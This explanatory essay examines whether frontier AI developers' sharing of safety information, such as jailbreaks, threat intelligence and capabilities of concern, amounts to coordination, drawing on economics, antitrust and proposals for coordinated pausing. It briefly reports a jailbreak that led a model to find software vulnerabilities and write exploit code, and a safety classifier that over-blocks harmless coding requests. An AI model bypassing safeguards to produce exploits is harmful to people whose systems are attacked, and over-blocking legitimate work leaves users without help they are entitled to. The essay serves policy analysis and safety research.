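# Does sharing safety information between AI developers count as coordination?

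## What AI developers share, and the three conditions for coordination

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They compete for the same customers but also share safety information, meaning knowledge about the hazards of AI models or defences against them. Under a voluntary agreement from March 2025, six of them (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) share this information through the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), an industry non-profit founded in 2023. Whether this counts as coordination depends on which of at least three common meanings of the word is used.

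In the simplest exchange, developer A finds a jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards, and discovers that it also works on developer B's model. A tells B, and B patches its model. Have A and B coordinated?

On a strict view, A and B have not yet coordinated. Coordination requires joint knowledge, a common benefit, and actions that differ from what each firm would do alone, and B would have closed the hole in its own product however it had learned of it. On a broader view, telling B already counts as coordination, because two rivals chose to make one of them safer. A competition lawyer would ask exactly what A told B, rather than whether to call it coordination, because sharing a jailbreak is different from sharing a release date.

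Something close to this happened in June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers found prompts that bypassed the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, a model Anthropic had just released. With these prompts, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. But Amazon had also raised its concerns with senior US officials, according to press accounts in Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model*, and on June 12 the government put export controls on the model. Because Anthropic faced export controls as well as a flaw to fix, this case doesn't show how it would have responded to a private email from Amazon, so the imaginary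 A and B are a clearer example.

### Five kinds of safety information

Jailbreaks are flaws in the models themselves, as is a weakness to data poisoning, where an attacker tampers with the data a model learns from. The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 progress update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, reports that members have shared information including security vulnerabilities and whole repositories of jailbreaks.

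Information about threats and misuse covers who is trying to break into or manipulate a model, and how. The Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been sharing such information to detect adversarial distillation, in which an outsider collects a model's answers to train a cheaper imitation. OpenAI confirmed its part, while the other two declined to comment. The companies have both safety and commercial motives, since an imitation may lack the original's guardrails and may also undercut it on price.

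Developers also share information about capabilities of concern, the FMF's term for model abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to build a biological weapon, attacking computer systems or acting autonomously. In its June 30 announcement that Fable 5 would return the next day, Anthropic wrote that Claude Mythos 5, the less restricted sibling of Fable 5, finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than any other model. A rival can take that as a warning, but can also use it to judge how far a competitor has advanced.

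A fourth kind covers incidents, tests and safety methods. In August 2026, over 120 technology organisations in an alliance around the chipmaker NVIDIA proposed a Shared AI Findings Exchange. Its draft principles include confidential reporting of incidents and near misses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*. Anthropic has published a draft scale for the severity of jailbreaks in cybersecurity, which it has been working on with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from 0 to 4 and combines how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many different tasks it works on, how little effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily an attacker can find it. The FMF has since published its own similar scale for all vendors. It is taking comments until December 21 and advises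 against relying on the scale before then, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. With a common scale, developers who call a jailbreak "high" will mean roughly the same thing.

Plans differ from all of this because they concern the developers' own future conduct. Most large developers have published a policy that sets out capability thresholds and what the company will do when a model approaches them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by an AI evaluation organisation, lists twelve companies with such policies. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), every FMF member has a framework that treats advanced cyber threats as a key risk. In its plan for jailbreaks, for example, Anthropic says it will start deploying preliminary mitigations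 for the most severe class as soon as it has confirmed the severity. This is a conditional commitment, a promise to act if others do the same or if a stated event occurs. Anthropic's condition is an event, so its commitment doesn't depend on what OpenAI or Google does.

The FMF agreement covers flaws, threats and capabilities of concern. It does not cover plans, the most useful information for predicting what a developer will do next, so rivals learn about those mainly through publication.

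*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes limiting what developers share with their rivals. Rivals would receive test results, accounts of incidents and near misses, evidence of dangerous capabilities, and descriptions of safeguards. Only governments would receive details of current and upcoming training runs, which are commercially sensitive. The paper acknowledges that the division is not always clear, because a state-of-the-art technique for aligning a model (getting it to behave as its developers intend) is both a safety measure and a capability.

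### Publication, private notice and reciprocal exchange

A developer can share the same safety information in different ways. It can publish the information, which makes it available to everyone, including attackers. It can privately notify the affected firm and expect nothing in return. Or it can join a reciprocal exchange, in which members receive information because they contribute it. Kolt and colleagues want a reciprocal scheme in which only developers that contribute information would receive any, which would give developers a reason to join and stop outsiders from free-riding.

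How developers share safety information tends to depend on what it contains. They can safely publish policies, but mostly not working jailbreaks. On Anthropic's draft scale, publishing a jailbreak makes it more serious, because a technique that is already public gets the full score for discoverability, while one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential can score zero. Meserole (2026), the FMF's director, told a hearing in June that the FMF publishes information about capabilities, risks and safety practices on its website and keeps a private channel for information about capabilities, vulnerabilities and threat intelligence.

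People also confuse "sharing" with two related activities. The Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, distinguishes the three as follows.

- Information sharing is the ongoing exchange of safety-relevant knowledge among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. It usually happens before anything has gone wrong, it runs in both directions, and it depends on trust.
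- Incident reporting is a formal notification to a government body that a qualifying incident has occurred. A specific event triggers it, it runs one way, and usually a law or an order requires it.
- Incident response is the work of containing an incident and recovering from it, in real time, with the affected developer in the lead.

In the jailbreak example, A's message to B is information sharing. If criminals had used the jailbreak to cause enough damage to cross a legal threshold, B's notice to the authorities would be incident reporting. The work B's engineers did on the patch would be incident response.

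The FMF keeps these apart because, it argues, companies will tell rivals less about near misses if doing so also triggers a legal duty to report them. That is plausible, though an association of the companies concerned could be expected to argue it. The brief calls incident response a "coordinated process" but describes information sharing as an exchange. As parties to the coordinated process, it lists the developer's own teams, its contractors and government agencies, but no rival developers.

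### The three conditions

In ordinary use, coordination is more than telling people things. Ruby, in *Coordination / Cooperation*, a reference entry on the forum LessWrong, describes it as the challenge of separate actors jointly choosing their actions so as to reach a good outcome, and gives driving on the same side of the road as an easy example. The strict view breaks this down into three conditions:

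1. Joint knowledge. The parties hold the relevant knowledge together.
2. Common benefit. What they do leaves all of them better off.
3. Actions that differ from unilateral ones. At least some of them do something they would not have done on their own.

Each condition can be read in more than one way. "Better off" could refer to the developers or to the public, and the distillation case suggests that their interests can differ. Keeping cheap imitations off the market helps the firms whose models were copied, but whether it helps everyone else depends on how dangerous the imitations are. In the jailbreak example, B clearly gains. A has helped a competitor, so it gains only if it cares about the wider damage or expects B to return the favour.

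"Joint knowledge" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. Suppose an outside researcher writes separately to A and to B about a jailbreak that works on both their models. Both firms now know about it. This is mutual knowledge, which they can have even if each believes the other doesn't know. If A then forwards the report to B, B knows that A knows, but A can't be sure that anyone at B has read the message. If B replies, A knows that B knows, but B can't be sure that the reply got through. Each further message confirms that the previous one was received, but its sender can't be sure that it was received in turn.

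If the two security teams instead get on a call, and everyone hears everyone else acknowledge the report, that settles all of these questions. The teams then have common knowledge, meaning that each knows about the jailbreak, knows that the other knows, knows that the other knows this, and so on without end. Let p be "the jailbreak works on both models" and let E(p) mean "both developers know p". Mutual knowledge requires only E(p), while common knowledge requires E(p), E(E(p)), E(E(E(p))) and so on to all be true.

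The extra layers of knowledge hardly matter for a patch, because B wants to fix the vulnerability whether or not A knows that B knows about it. These layers matter when what B should do depends on what A will do.

The standard case is a collective action problem, in which all would gain if all held back, but each has reason not to. Suppose the jailbreak points to a deeper weakness, which both firms could fix properly if they delayed their next release by three months. Both would prefer that both wait. But if A waits alone, it loses customers to B for three months, and if B waits, A can win customers by not waiting. B has the same incentives, so both release on schedule. In a post on safety cooperation, OpenAI similarly wrote that companies developing similar products can feel pushed to rush them to market and do less safety work first, especially where outside regulation is weak.

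Common knowledge of the weakness does not solve this problem. Even if both firms know about the weakness, and know that they both know, either one would still lose by waiting alone. Each needs a reason to expect the other to wait.

### Two baselines

The third condition compares what a developer did with what it would have done alone, using either of two baselines. The uninformed baseline is what the developer would have done without the shared information. The informed baseline is what it would have done alone with the same information, expecting the other developers not to adjust.

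Here is what B does in the running example, on the assumption that the patch is cheap and the delay is expensive.

| B's action | B never hears of the jailbreak (uninformed baseline) | B hears of it and expects no change from A (informed baseline) | B hears of it and is confident that A will do the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches its model | No | Yes | Yes |
| Delays its next release | No | No | Yes |

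The patch is a changed action against the uninformed baseline, because without A's message B would have left the hole open, at least until someone else found it. Against the informed baseline it is not, since B would have patched on the strength of the information alone, whatever its source. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) give this some support in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, where they write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn about it, although a company that can fix one may not do so. The delay is a changed action on either baseline, because B delays only in the last column.

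People disagree about whether sharing is coordination largely because they use different baselines. Someone who says that sharing "changes what developers do" is usually comparing with a world in which the message never arrived, and is right about that. Others reply that the developers are "only acting in their own interest", but they are comparing with a world in which the message arrived and each firm then acted independently. The two sides can agree on every fact about the patch and still disagree about whether to call it coordination.

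Real patches don't always belong in the top row. Anthropic reports that its new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, which tends to annoy paying users. If B would lose enough customers by closing a hole, it may want A to close the same hole first, and the patch then becomes more like the delay.

The table also leaves out A's own action, which was sending the message. If A would have sent it expecting nothing in return, the disclosure was unilateral. But if A disclosed only because it belongs to a reciprocal exchange and expects B to disclose in turn, then A would not have sent the message acting alone, even on the informed baseline. In that case, the disclosure is itself the changed action that the strict view requires, and it happened before B started writing the patch.

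## The strict view: sharing is not coordination until behaviour is adjusted

Nobody seems to have set out all three conditions together for AI developers. The conditions come from separate literatures, most of which predate these companies. Political scientists and economists wanted to know when governments had actually changed what they did because of one another, and competition authorities asked the same about firms. Nearly all of these writers require changed actions. Fewer require a common benefit, and joint knowledge has the least support.

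### Who requires which condition

Keohane's *After Hegemony* (1984) builds on a definition that the political scientist Charles Lindblom published in 1965. Lindblom counts a set of decisions as coordinated if the people making them have adjusted them so that each decision does less harm to the others, or so that something makes up for the harm. The adjustment can be partial or occasional.

Keohane, who studies how states work together without a dominant power, also requires a common benefit. In his sense, governments cooperate when the policies each one actually follows result from mutual adjustment and its partners think those policies help them reach their own goals. The partners needn't benefit equally.

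Economists who studied coordination between finance ministries and central banks often used a 1984 definition by Henry Wallich. Fischer (1987) quotes it in *International Macroeconomic Policy Coordination*, where coordination implies "a significant modification of national policies in recognition of international economic interdependence". The words "in recognition of" mean that governments must change their policies because of that interdependence. A government that cuts spending because its own budget is in trouble has modified its policy but hasn't coordinated with its neighbours, even if they welcome the cut.

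Humpage (1990), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to International Macroeconomic Policy Coordination*, comes closest to requiring all three conditions, though for countries. He separates two activities. In one, countries share information about the world economy, including how each intends to respond to events, but set their policies independently. In the other, they set policies jointly and try to maximise their joint welfare. He calls only the joint policy-setting "coordination", and adds that it presupposes the sharing of information but that sharing does not presuppose coordination. (His word for the sharing is "cooperation", which is confusing, because Keohane uses "cooperation" for the adjusting.)

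By this standard, frontier developers share less than governments that only exchange information. The governments Humpage describes tell one another what they intend to do, but the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) agreement does not cover plans.

"Common benefit" has to mean the benefit the parties expected when they acted. At the Bonn summit of 1978, West Germany agreed to expand its budget in exchange for an American commitment to raise US oil prices to the world level. Fischer calls this a much-quoted example of coordination, but reports that many people later thought it a mistake, after a second oil shock and higher inflation. If coordination had to turn out well, nobody could have said in 1978 whether the two governments were coordinating.

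Humpage treats shared information as necessary for coordination, as does Thygesen (1992) in *The Case for Policy Coordination in the Group of Seven*, but neither requires common knowledge. Keohane doesn't even require the parties to talk. He writes that one country can defer to another or present it with a fait accompli.

Competition authorities reached a similar idea while trying to prevent coordination. The merger guidelines that the US Department of Justice published in 1992 define coordinated interaction as actions that are profitable for each firm in a group "only as a result of the accommodating reactions of the others". A firm that raises its price acts unilaterally if it would profit even if its rivals kept theirs low, but the firms have coordinated if it profits only because its rivals raise theirs too. Firms can do this without communicating. When it announced the guidelines, the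 department said it had dropped the older term "collusion" to make clear that its concerns extended to tacit collusion (US Department of Justice, 1992).

Under those guidelines, key information about rivals may make it easier for firms to reach terms and to catch a firm that breaks them, but the Department doesn't treat having the information as coordination. The US Department of Justice's later *Merger Guidelines* make the same distinction. Under these, a firm coordinates tacitly if, for example, it softens a competitive move because it expects rivals to respond in kind, while exchanging information through a trade association is one of several things that raise the risk of such behaviour.

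Under the strict view, coordination requires at least one developer to do something that makes sense for it only because of what it expects another developer to do. The developers do not need a contract, or even a conversation.

### Why two patches on the same day are not coordination

Suppose a researcher sends A and B a single email about the jailbreak, with both firms in the address line, and both patch their models that afternoon. Customers would probably call this a coordinated response. The strict argument that it wasn't goes like this:

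1. The jailbreak exposes A's users to harm, which gives A a reason to patch.
2. That reason is just as strong if B does nothing. If B had gone out of business that morning, A would still have patched.
3. The same is true of B.
4. So neither firm adjusted to the other. Their actions match because they had the same facts and the same kind of interest.

Each firm could see that the other had received the email, so they had joint knowledge, and both benefited. The only missing element is a change in what the firms did relative to the informed baseline.

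Keohane calls this situation harmony. Actors are in harmony when each pursues its own interest without regard for the others and automatically helps them reach their goals. His example is the idealised market of the classical economists. He distinguishes harmony from cooperation by first asking whether the actors' policies already suit one another. If they do, nobody needs to adjust. If they don't, he asks whether the actors try to adjust. They cooperate if they try and succeed, and the result is discord if they don't try. He therefore sees cooperation as a response to real or potential conflict: "Without the specter of conflict, there is no need to cooperate."

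A and B are in conflict over the three-month delay but not over the patch, so on Keohane's account they can cooperate only on the delay.

Keohane's scheme fits less well if A found the jailbreak and told B. He writes that actors in harmony don't need to communicate. The firms' interests agreed here, but B couldn't have patched a hole it didn't know about. Someone with the strict view would answer that A gave B the information and B then patched the hole in its own interest. That seems right about B, but it leaves open how to describe what A did.

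Humpage's model makes the same point with some mathematics. Take two countries with policies C1 and C2, and let the welfare of each, U1 and U2, depend on both policies. Without coordination, country 1 chooses C1 to make U1 as large as possible, taking C2 as given, and country 2 chooses C2 to make U2 as large as possible, taking C1 as given. With coordination, they choose C1 and C2 together to maximise

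wU1 + (1 − w)U2,

where w is a weight between 0 and 1 that they have to negotiate. In the uncoordinated case, Humpage assumes that both countries have perfect knowledge of the model. They have nothing left to tell each other, and he still calls the outcome the "no-coordination equilibrium". Usually some other pair of policies would make at least one country better off without hurting the other, but neither moves there alone.

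Humpage calls this one-round version "hopelessly artificial", because real governments deal with each other repeatedly. In repeated games, countries can build reputations and independently adopt what looks like a coordinated policy, while keeping the option of returning to the uncoordinated one. This would still pass the strict test, because each country holds to the policy only while it expects the other to do the same.

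### Two meanings of the word

Part of the disagreement is about what the word "coordination" means. Klein and Orsborn (2009), in *Concatenate Coordination and Mutual Coordination*, searched major works and leading journals in economics for the word and found two meanings. From about 1880, economists used it for the way a firm fits its activities together productively, or a transport system fits together its routes and trips. In the 1930s Friedrich Hayek and others extended this meaning to systems that nobody directs. Klein and Orsborn call it concatenate coordination, from the word for linking things in a chain. The second meaning, which they call mutual coordination, came with Thomas Schelling and game theory and refers to people meshing their actions with one another's. They report that it now overshadows the older meaning.

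A channel that quickly gets each jailbreak to the engineers who can fix it is an example of good concatenate coordination. An outside observer would see that the industry's defences fit together well, even if no developer has changed its plans because of another. The strict view is about mutual coordination, which requires developers to make such changes. An official who praises the industry's "coordinated defences" and a critic who says the companies have never coordinated may therefore both be right, the official about concatenate coordination and the critic about mutual coordination.

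The mutual meaning of coordination is also the source of the best argument for requiring joint knowledge. Driving on the right is sensible only if other people do it too, so a driver needs some grounds for expecting them to. The same is true of delaying a release. Suppose A delays because it guesses that B is about to do the same, and B delays because a data centre is late. Both firms gain, and A acted differently because of what it expected from B. But A was lucky, since it knew nothing about B's reasons and would have no basis for making the same guess again. It is much less clear whether full common knowledge is necessary.

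### Credit for restraint nobody exercised

Calling parallel patches coordination becomes a problem when someone relies on the word to predict what developers will do next.

Suppose both firms delay a release by a month because the flaw is so bad that customers would refuse the product. Neither gives anything up, since the launch would have failed. The firms announce that the industry has coordinated a delay on safety grounds, and legislators conclude that voluntary restraint works. A year later the firms find a weakness that customers can't see. Waiting would now cost them money, and each would wait only if the other did. Both launch on schedule. The legislators had taken the earlier delay as evidence that the firms would also wait in a case like this, but each firm had delayed only because its product wouldn't have sold.

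The same mistake is possible with information sharing. If a firm shares fifty jailbreaks with other developers, that is weak evidence about whether it would hold back a model while a rival launched, because sharing jailbreaks requires a far smaller sacrifice.

The record of governments suggests that the gap between sharing information and adjusting behaviour can be wide. Humpage writes that history shows countries are eager to share information with their allies but more reserved about coordinating their economic goals, and he asks why. Fischer had expected much the same a few years earlier: governments would keep exchanging information in many international meetings but would reach agreements only occasionally, when they could strike a bargain. Using one word for both activities would have hidden this pattern. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025)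 comes close to doing so, since its definition of coordination includes parties that merely acknowledge shared viewpoints.

### Coordinated pausing, step by step

For a scheme in which developers would clearly have to adjust, the best-developed example is a proposal by two researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing* (2023), wanted to know what frontier developers should do when one of them finds that a model has sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Their answer has five steps:

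1. Developers or outside testers evaluate frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as discovering software vulnerabilities or developing biological weapons.
2. A developer whose model fails the evaluations stops training it. The developer also stops work on similar models, restricts access to any it has already released, and holds back related research.
3. The other developers learn of the discovery, and they also pause work on similar models.
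4. During the pause, the developer contains the model, works out why it failed, and makes it safer. The others take corresponding measures where appropriate.
5. Developers resume only once they have reached certain safety thresholds.

The change from notice to adjustment happens partway through step 3. Suppose A's model turns out to be alarmingly good at cyberattacks, so A stops training and tells B, which has a similar model half trained. So far B has only received information. If B then runs the same evaluation on its own model, sees the model fail, and stops, this is step 2 again with B in A's place, and B would have stopped on the information alone. But if B's model passes and B stops anyway because A and the other developers have stopped, B has given up something it would have kept if it had expected the others to carry on.

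To an outsider, both cases look like B pausing after A's message. In an awkward case between the two, B's model passes, but A's result frightens B enough that it would have paused whatever anyone else did. Alaga and Schuett would call all the pauses in step 3 coordinated, but on the strict view only those that depend on other developers' pausing are.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme, which differ mainly in who takes charge of it.

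| Version | How other developers find out | What makes them pause | Who decides when they resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Published evaluation results | Public pressure, helped by whistleblowers | Each developer for itself |
| Pausing agreement | The developer tells them | A contract with penalties, which the developers monitor | The developers together |
| Mutual auditor | The auditor tells them | Commitments to a shared auditor, which monitors them | The auditor |
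| Required pausing | A regulator tells them | Law, with fines | The regulator |

Voluntary pausing is closest to what developers already do, and Alaga and Schuett consider it the most feasible version but the least desirable. It's also the hardest to classify. If the public would punish B for carrying on regardless of what A did, B pauses in its own interest. But Alaga and Schuett expect more pressure on a developer once people know that several others have paused. In that case B's pause depends on the other developers' pauses, even if the companies never speak to each other.

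With a pausing agreement, the adjustment comes before the notice. If A and B each sign only because the other signs, each has already accepted a restriction it would have refused alone, perhaps years before any model fails an evaluation. A's later notice only triggers the pause they agreed to. The agreement also has the parts that successful coordination needs according to the 1992 merger guidelines, which are terms the firms find worth keeping and a way to detect and punish firms that break them. The punishment may be too weak, though, because a developer could pay the penalty instead of pausing, as Alaga and Schuett point out. They also leave open whether such a contract would be legal under competition law.

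They suggested that the FMF could run a variant in which members would have to notify it of failed evaluations and pause when it told them that another member's model had failed. The information-sharing agreement that members reached in 2025 resembles the notification requirement, since it covers capabilities of concern, but it doesn't include a requirement to pause.

Alaga and Schuett find the mutual auditor particularly promising. An auditor that tests every developer's models can pass on a warning without the developers contacting each other directly. Alaga and Schuett concede that a pause could cost a developer millions or even billions of dollars in revenue, and that developers might accept this risk only if their main competitors also took part. This is almost exactly the condition in the merger guidelines, where each firm finds it worthwhile to hold back only because the others do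 too.

Required pausing would probably change behaviour most reliably, and Alaga and Schuett think governments should eventually introduce it. Yet it may involve the least coordination between developers. Each would pause, whatever the others did, because the law required it to and a regulator could fine it if it didn't. The regulator would coordinate the developers, in Klein and Orsborn's concatenate sense.

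The scheme also shows why the strict view requires a common benefit. Alaga and Schuett worry that a leading developer might dishonestly trigger a pause to delay its competitors, or that a developer that had fallen behind might trigger one to catch up. In either case, all the firms would know about the alleged danger and adjust their behaviour in response to one another. But one firm would be using the scheme against the rest, which is closer to sabotage than to coordination.

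All of this is still only a proposal. Alaga and Schuett wrote that they had no empirical evidence for its benefits, only arguments for why it might work. They do cite a survey of 51 experts, 93% of whom agreed that AI labs should pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The survey statement didn't mention capabilities in a rival's model, so it supports step 2 much better than step 3.

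### "Useful" and "coordinated" are different claims

The main objection to the strict view is that it excludes exchanges that clearly do good. A's message protected B's users and perhaps many other people. It seems perverse to say that two rivals who have just fixed a dangerous flaw haven't coordinated, while reserving the word for a pause that may never happen. Thygesen gives the objection some support. He holds that coordination goes beyond exchanging information, but he also thinks that an exchange may in itself significantly affect national policies, by making them consistent and reducing conflicts over shared targets.

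Thygesen's point is compatible with the strict view. If two finance ministers hear each other's plans and then revise their own so that the plans fit together, the revision is coordination under the strict test, and the exchange caused it. But the ministers could have learned the same things and left their plans unchanged, so it helps to have separate words for the exchange and the revision.

More generally, an exchange can be useful without being coordinated, as the patch shows. Coordination can also be harmful or unwelcome. Rivals who tacitly keep their prices high are coordinating at their customers' expense, and the Bonn agreement was coordination that many people came to regret. If every useful exchange counted as coordination by definition, the word would imply approval, and it would be hard to ask whether more coordination would be a good thing.

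Companies may share less safety information if they get no praise for it. That would be a reason to praise them for sharing, but we can do so without calling it coordination.

The strict view also counts more cases as coordination than it seems to. Suppose A would normally publish the jailbreak straight away in a research paper, but delays it for a month so that B can patch first. A has changed its behaviour to spare B some harm, which is enough to count as coordination for Lindblom, even without a contract or a pause in training. Whether the delay meets all three conditions depends on whether A also expects to benefit, for instance because B will do the same for A next time.

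A more serious difficulty is that the test depends on what a developer would have done otherwise, which outsiders can't observe. Companies have a motive to describe any delay as a sacrifice, and a rival or a regulator may be unable to check. Even the people who made the decision may not know whether they would have gone ahead if they had expected a competitor to launch. So under the strict view, people often won't know whether developers coordinated. If the exchange itself counts as coordination, they only have to find out whether it took place.

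## The broad view: an exchange of information is already coordination

People who say that sharing information is already coordination can appeal to how people use the word, to the many cases in which people converge without an agreement, or to the fact that rivals who agree to exchange information are already doing something together. The last argument is the strongest because it can succeed even if we accept the strict view's conditions for coordination.

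### Managing dependencies

Malone and Crowston's *The Interdisciplinary Study of Coordination* (1994) defines coordination as "managing dependencies between activities". They wanted a definition that would fit people, computer systems and even honey bees, so it doesn't require the parties to agree on anything or give anything up.

One common dependency is between an activity that produces something and another that uses it. Malone and Crowston break this down as follows:

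- Prerequisites. The second activity can't begin until the first is finished, so something has to notify the people waiting to start. In their example, an engineer knows she can begin when a car designer's drawing arrives in her in-box.
- Transfer. The product has to get from one activity to the other. When the product is information, this is simply communication.
- Usability. The people who receive the product have to be able to use it, which is one reason for having standards.

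Developer A's message about the jailbreak deals with all of these. B's engineers can't start on a patch until they know about it, and the message both notifies them and gives them the information they need. If A also rates the jailbreak on a severity scale both firms use, B knows how urgent it is. On this definition, A and B have coordinated once B's engineers understand the message, and what B does next affects only how well they have coordinated.

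Malone and Crowston also summarise research on how organisations handle dependencies. An organisation can set standard rules in advance, put one person in charge, or let everyone keep adjusting to everyone else, which researchers call mutual adjustment. Mutual adjustment is only one of several methods in this research, whereas Lindblom and Keohane treat it as the whole of coordination or cooperation. Someone with the broad view could fairly object that the strict view covers only one method of coordination.

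Still, usage can't settle much, because it varies. Malone and Crowston list ten conflicting earlier definitions of coordination. One requires only that entities with different information communicate and process that information within a system, and the FMF exchange easily meets it. Another requires people to adjust their individual efforts harmoniously towards a larger goal, so an exchange that changes nobody's efforts would not qualify.

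Writers on AI policy often use "coordination" broadly. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, counts information sharing as voluntary coordination, along with joint safety testing and pooling resources. His table of ways for developers to work together includes both an agreed pause in development and the exchange of alignment methods, evaluation metrics and best practices. He expects such exchanges to spread good safety techniques quickly and save firms from repeating one another's work.

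Felstead is asking what antitrust law should allow, though, not trying to define coordination. His title has "collaboration" and his page headers have "coordination", and he uses the two words interchangeably, since his question doesn't require him to separate them. His list is good evidence of how people talk, but weak evidence that an exchange and a pause have much in common.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* defines its terms more carefully. Under its definitions, parties coordinate if they acknowledge shared viewpoints or agree to pursue common goals independently and in parallel. They collaborate if they pursue shared goals jointly. "Cooperation" covers both. The paper's example of coordination is the Seoul Ministerial Statement, in which ministers from 27 countries and the EU affirmed that they wanted AI used for good but didn't commit to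 any joint effort. Its example of collaboration is a joint testing exercise by the American and British AI safety institutes.

Coordination is therefore the less demanding activity in this scheme, whereas Humpage uses the word for the more demanding one. The FMF's channel might even qualify as collaboration, since FMF members maintain it together for a shared purpose. The researchers acknowledge in a footnote that academics disagree about what these words mean.

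They also give an example closer to A's message. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent someone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The US helped its rival because an accident could have hurt both countries. The researchers call this cooperation, which seems natural, but the US shared the designs unilaterally, so it's hard to say whether this was coordination or collaboration in their sense.

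### Converging without an agreement

Grace (2022) writes in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that people tend to imagine coordination as a central agreement that includes every party and that each party is constantly tempted to break. She thinks this makes slowing down AI sound harder than it is, because large groups often converge on the same behaviour without one.

Her simplest example is that almost nobody eats sand, because people know enough about it to realise they don't want to. She argues that if AI is dangerous enough to be a bad bet for whoever builds it, building it is like eating sand. Spreading good information could then be enough to make most developers hold back, although irrational people and people with unusual values would remain a problem.

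On the strict view, avoiding sand is what Keohane calls harmony rather than coordination, since each person would avoid sand whatever everyone else ate. But another of Grace's examples passes the strict test. Hardly anyone wears Victorian clothes in the street, even people who think they look better than modern ones, because it would be odd to wear them when nobody else does. Each person's choice depends on other people's choices, though they have made no agreement. Since the strict view also counts this as coordination, it differs from Grace's only on cases like sand.

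Grace's simplified models of an AI race help to show when information is enough. Two players each decide whether to build. Building costs 1. If only one player builds and the world survives, the builder takes 10 from the other. If anyone builds, there is some probability p that everything is destroyed, which costs each player 10. Grace works through the case where p is 50%. For any p, the expected payoff to one player is:

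| This player | The other player doesn't build | The other player builds |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't build | 0 | −10 |
| Builds | 9 − 20p | −1 − 10p |

If the other player doesn't build, building is worse than not building when 9 − 20p is less than 0, so when p is above 45%. If the other player does build, building is still worse when −1 − 10p is less than −10, so when p is above 90%. This gives three cases:

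- Below 45%, each player does better by building, whatever the other does.
- Between 45% and 90%, each player wants to do whatever the other does.
- Above 90%, each player does better by not building, whatever the other does.

Suppose both players think p is 30%, and new evidence raises their estimate to 95%. Both stop, as they would stop eating something they had just learned was poisonous. But if the evidence only raises their estimate to 60%, each should stop if the other stops and build if the other builds. Neither can learn from the evidence which the other will do.

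Grace stresses that the numbers are made up, and that the loss from human extinction would be far more than ten times the cost of research. The model's exact thresholds therefore don't apply to real companies. Still, the model shows that her sand argument works only if the danger is so great that holding back is the better choice even if nobody else does. She accepts that few people are that pessimistic about AI.

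Her later essay fits the broad view less well. In *An easy coordination problem?*, Grace (2026) asks what exactly prevents a pause when Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei all say that AI poses a huge risk. She asks whether a mutual pause would really fail to happen if the four of them talked and decided they wanted one. She doubts that the difficulty of verification would stop them, or that they would be unable to reach China's leader. The essay consists mostly of questions and doesn't show that a pause would be easy. But Grace treats the pause as the coordination problem and a conversation between the four men as a way to solve it, so even she isn't counting the conversation itself as coordination here.

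### When sharing is a joint act

The argument from agreement doesn't depend on a broad definition. Suppose that a developer loses 1 by disclosing a jailbreak, because the disclosure helps a competitor, and that the competitor gains 3. If neither discloses, both get 0. If both disclose, each gains 3 and loses 1, for a net gain of 2. But a developer that keeps quiet while the other discloses gets the full 3, and one that discloses alone loses 1, so each has a reason to keep quiet whatever the other does.

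Sharing safety information is itself a collective action problem. In Humpage's model, C1 and C2 could stand for how much each firm discloses. If A and B agree to exchange jailbreaks, and each keeps disclosing only because it expects the other to, they have coordinated on the strict view, even if the agreement doesn't change which models they release or when.

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) agreement of March 2025 is the obvious real example. All member firms signed it, according to the forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The FMF had spent the previous year working with the members' experts and lawyers to decide what the agreement should cover and to set up legal protections. The agreement is deliberately narrow and focuses on major risks to national security and public safety, such as advanced cyber threats and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear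 weapons. At first, members could share information only with one another.

The FMF has revealed little about how notices pass between firms. Before the agreement, it tried out briefings on work that members had already published, including OpenAI's threat reports and several jailbreaking vulnerabilities from Anthropic. It then helped notify researchers in similar roles at the other firms. This suggests that specialists receive the notices and the FMF acts as a go-between, though the confidential channel may now work differently.

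The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 lists improved safety protocols, as well as vulnerabilities and jailbreaks, among the information members had shared. The FMF reported that this had supported the firms' safety work, and that its legal and technical systems kept the exchange confidential, protected intellectual property and ensured compliance with antitrust law. It had also used the agreement to develop guidance and evaluation datasets for dual-use prompts, which could serve either legitimate work or an attack. It planned to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier developers. The Hindustan Times reported that members have also used the channel to detect model copying.

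Much of the evidence on whether this is coordination isn't public. The update contains no count of notices, no named case, and no example of a model that a firm changed or held back because of a notice. Felstead found very few public details about how the exchange works. The FMF's two announcements also don't cover whether a member must share anything, how quickly it must share, or what happens to a firm that receives information without sharing any.

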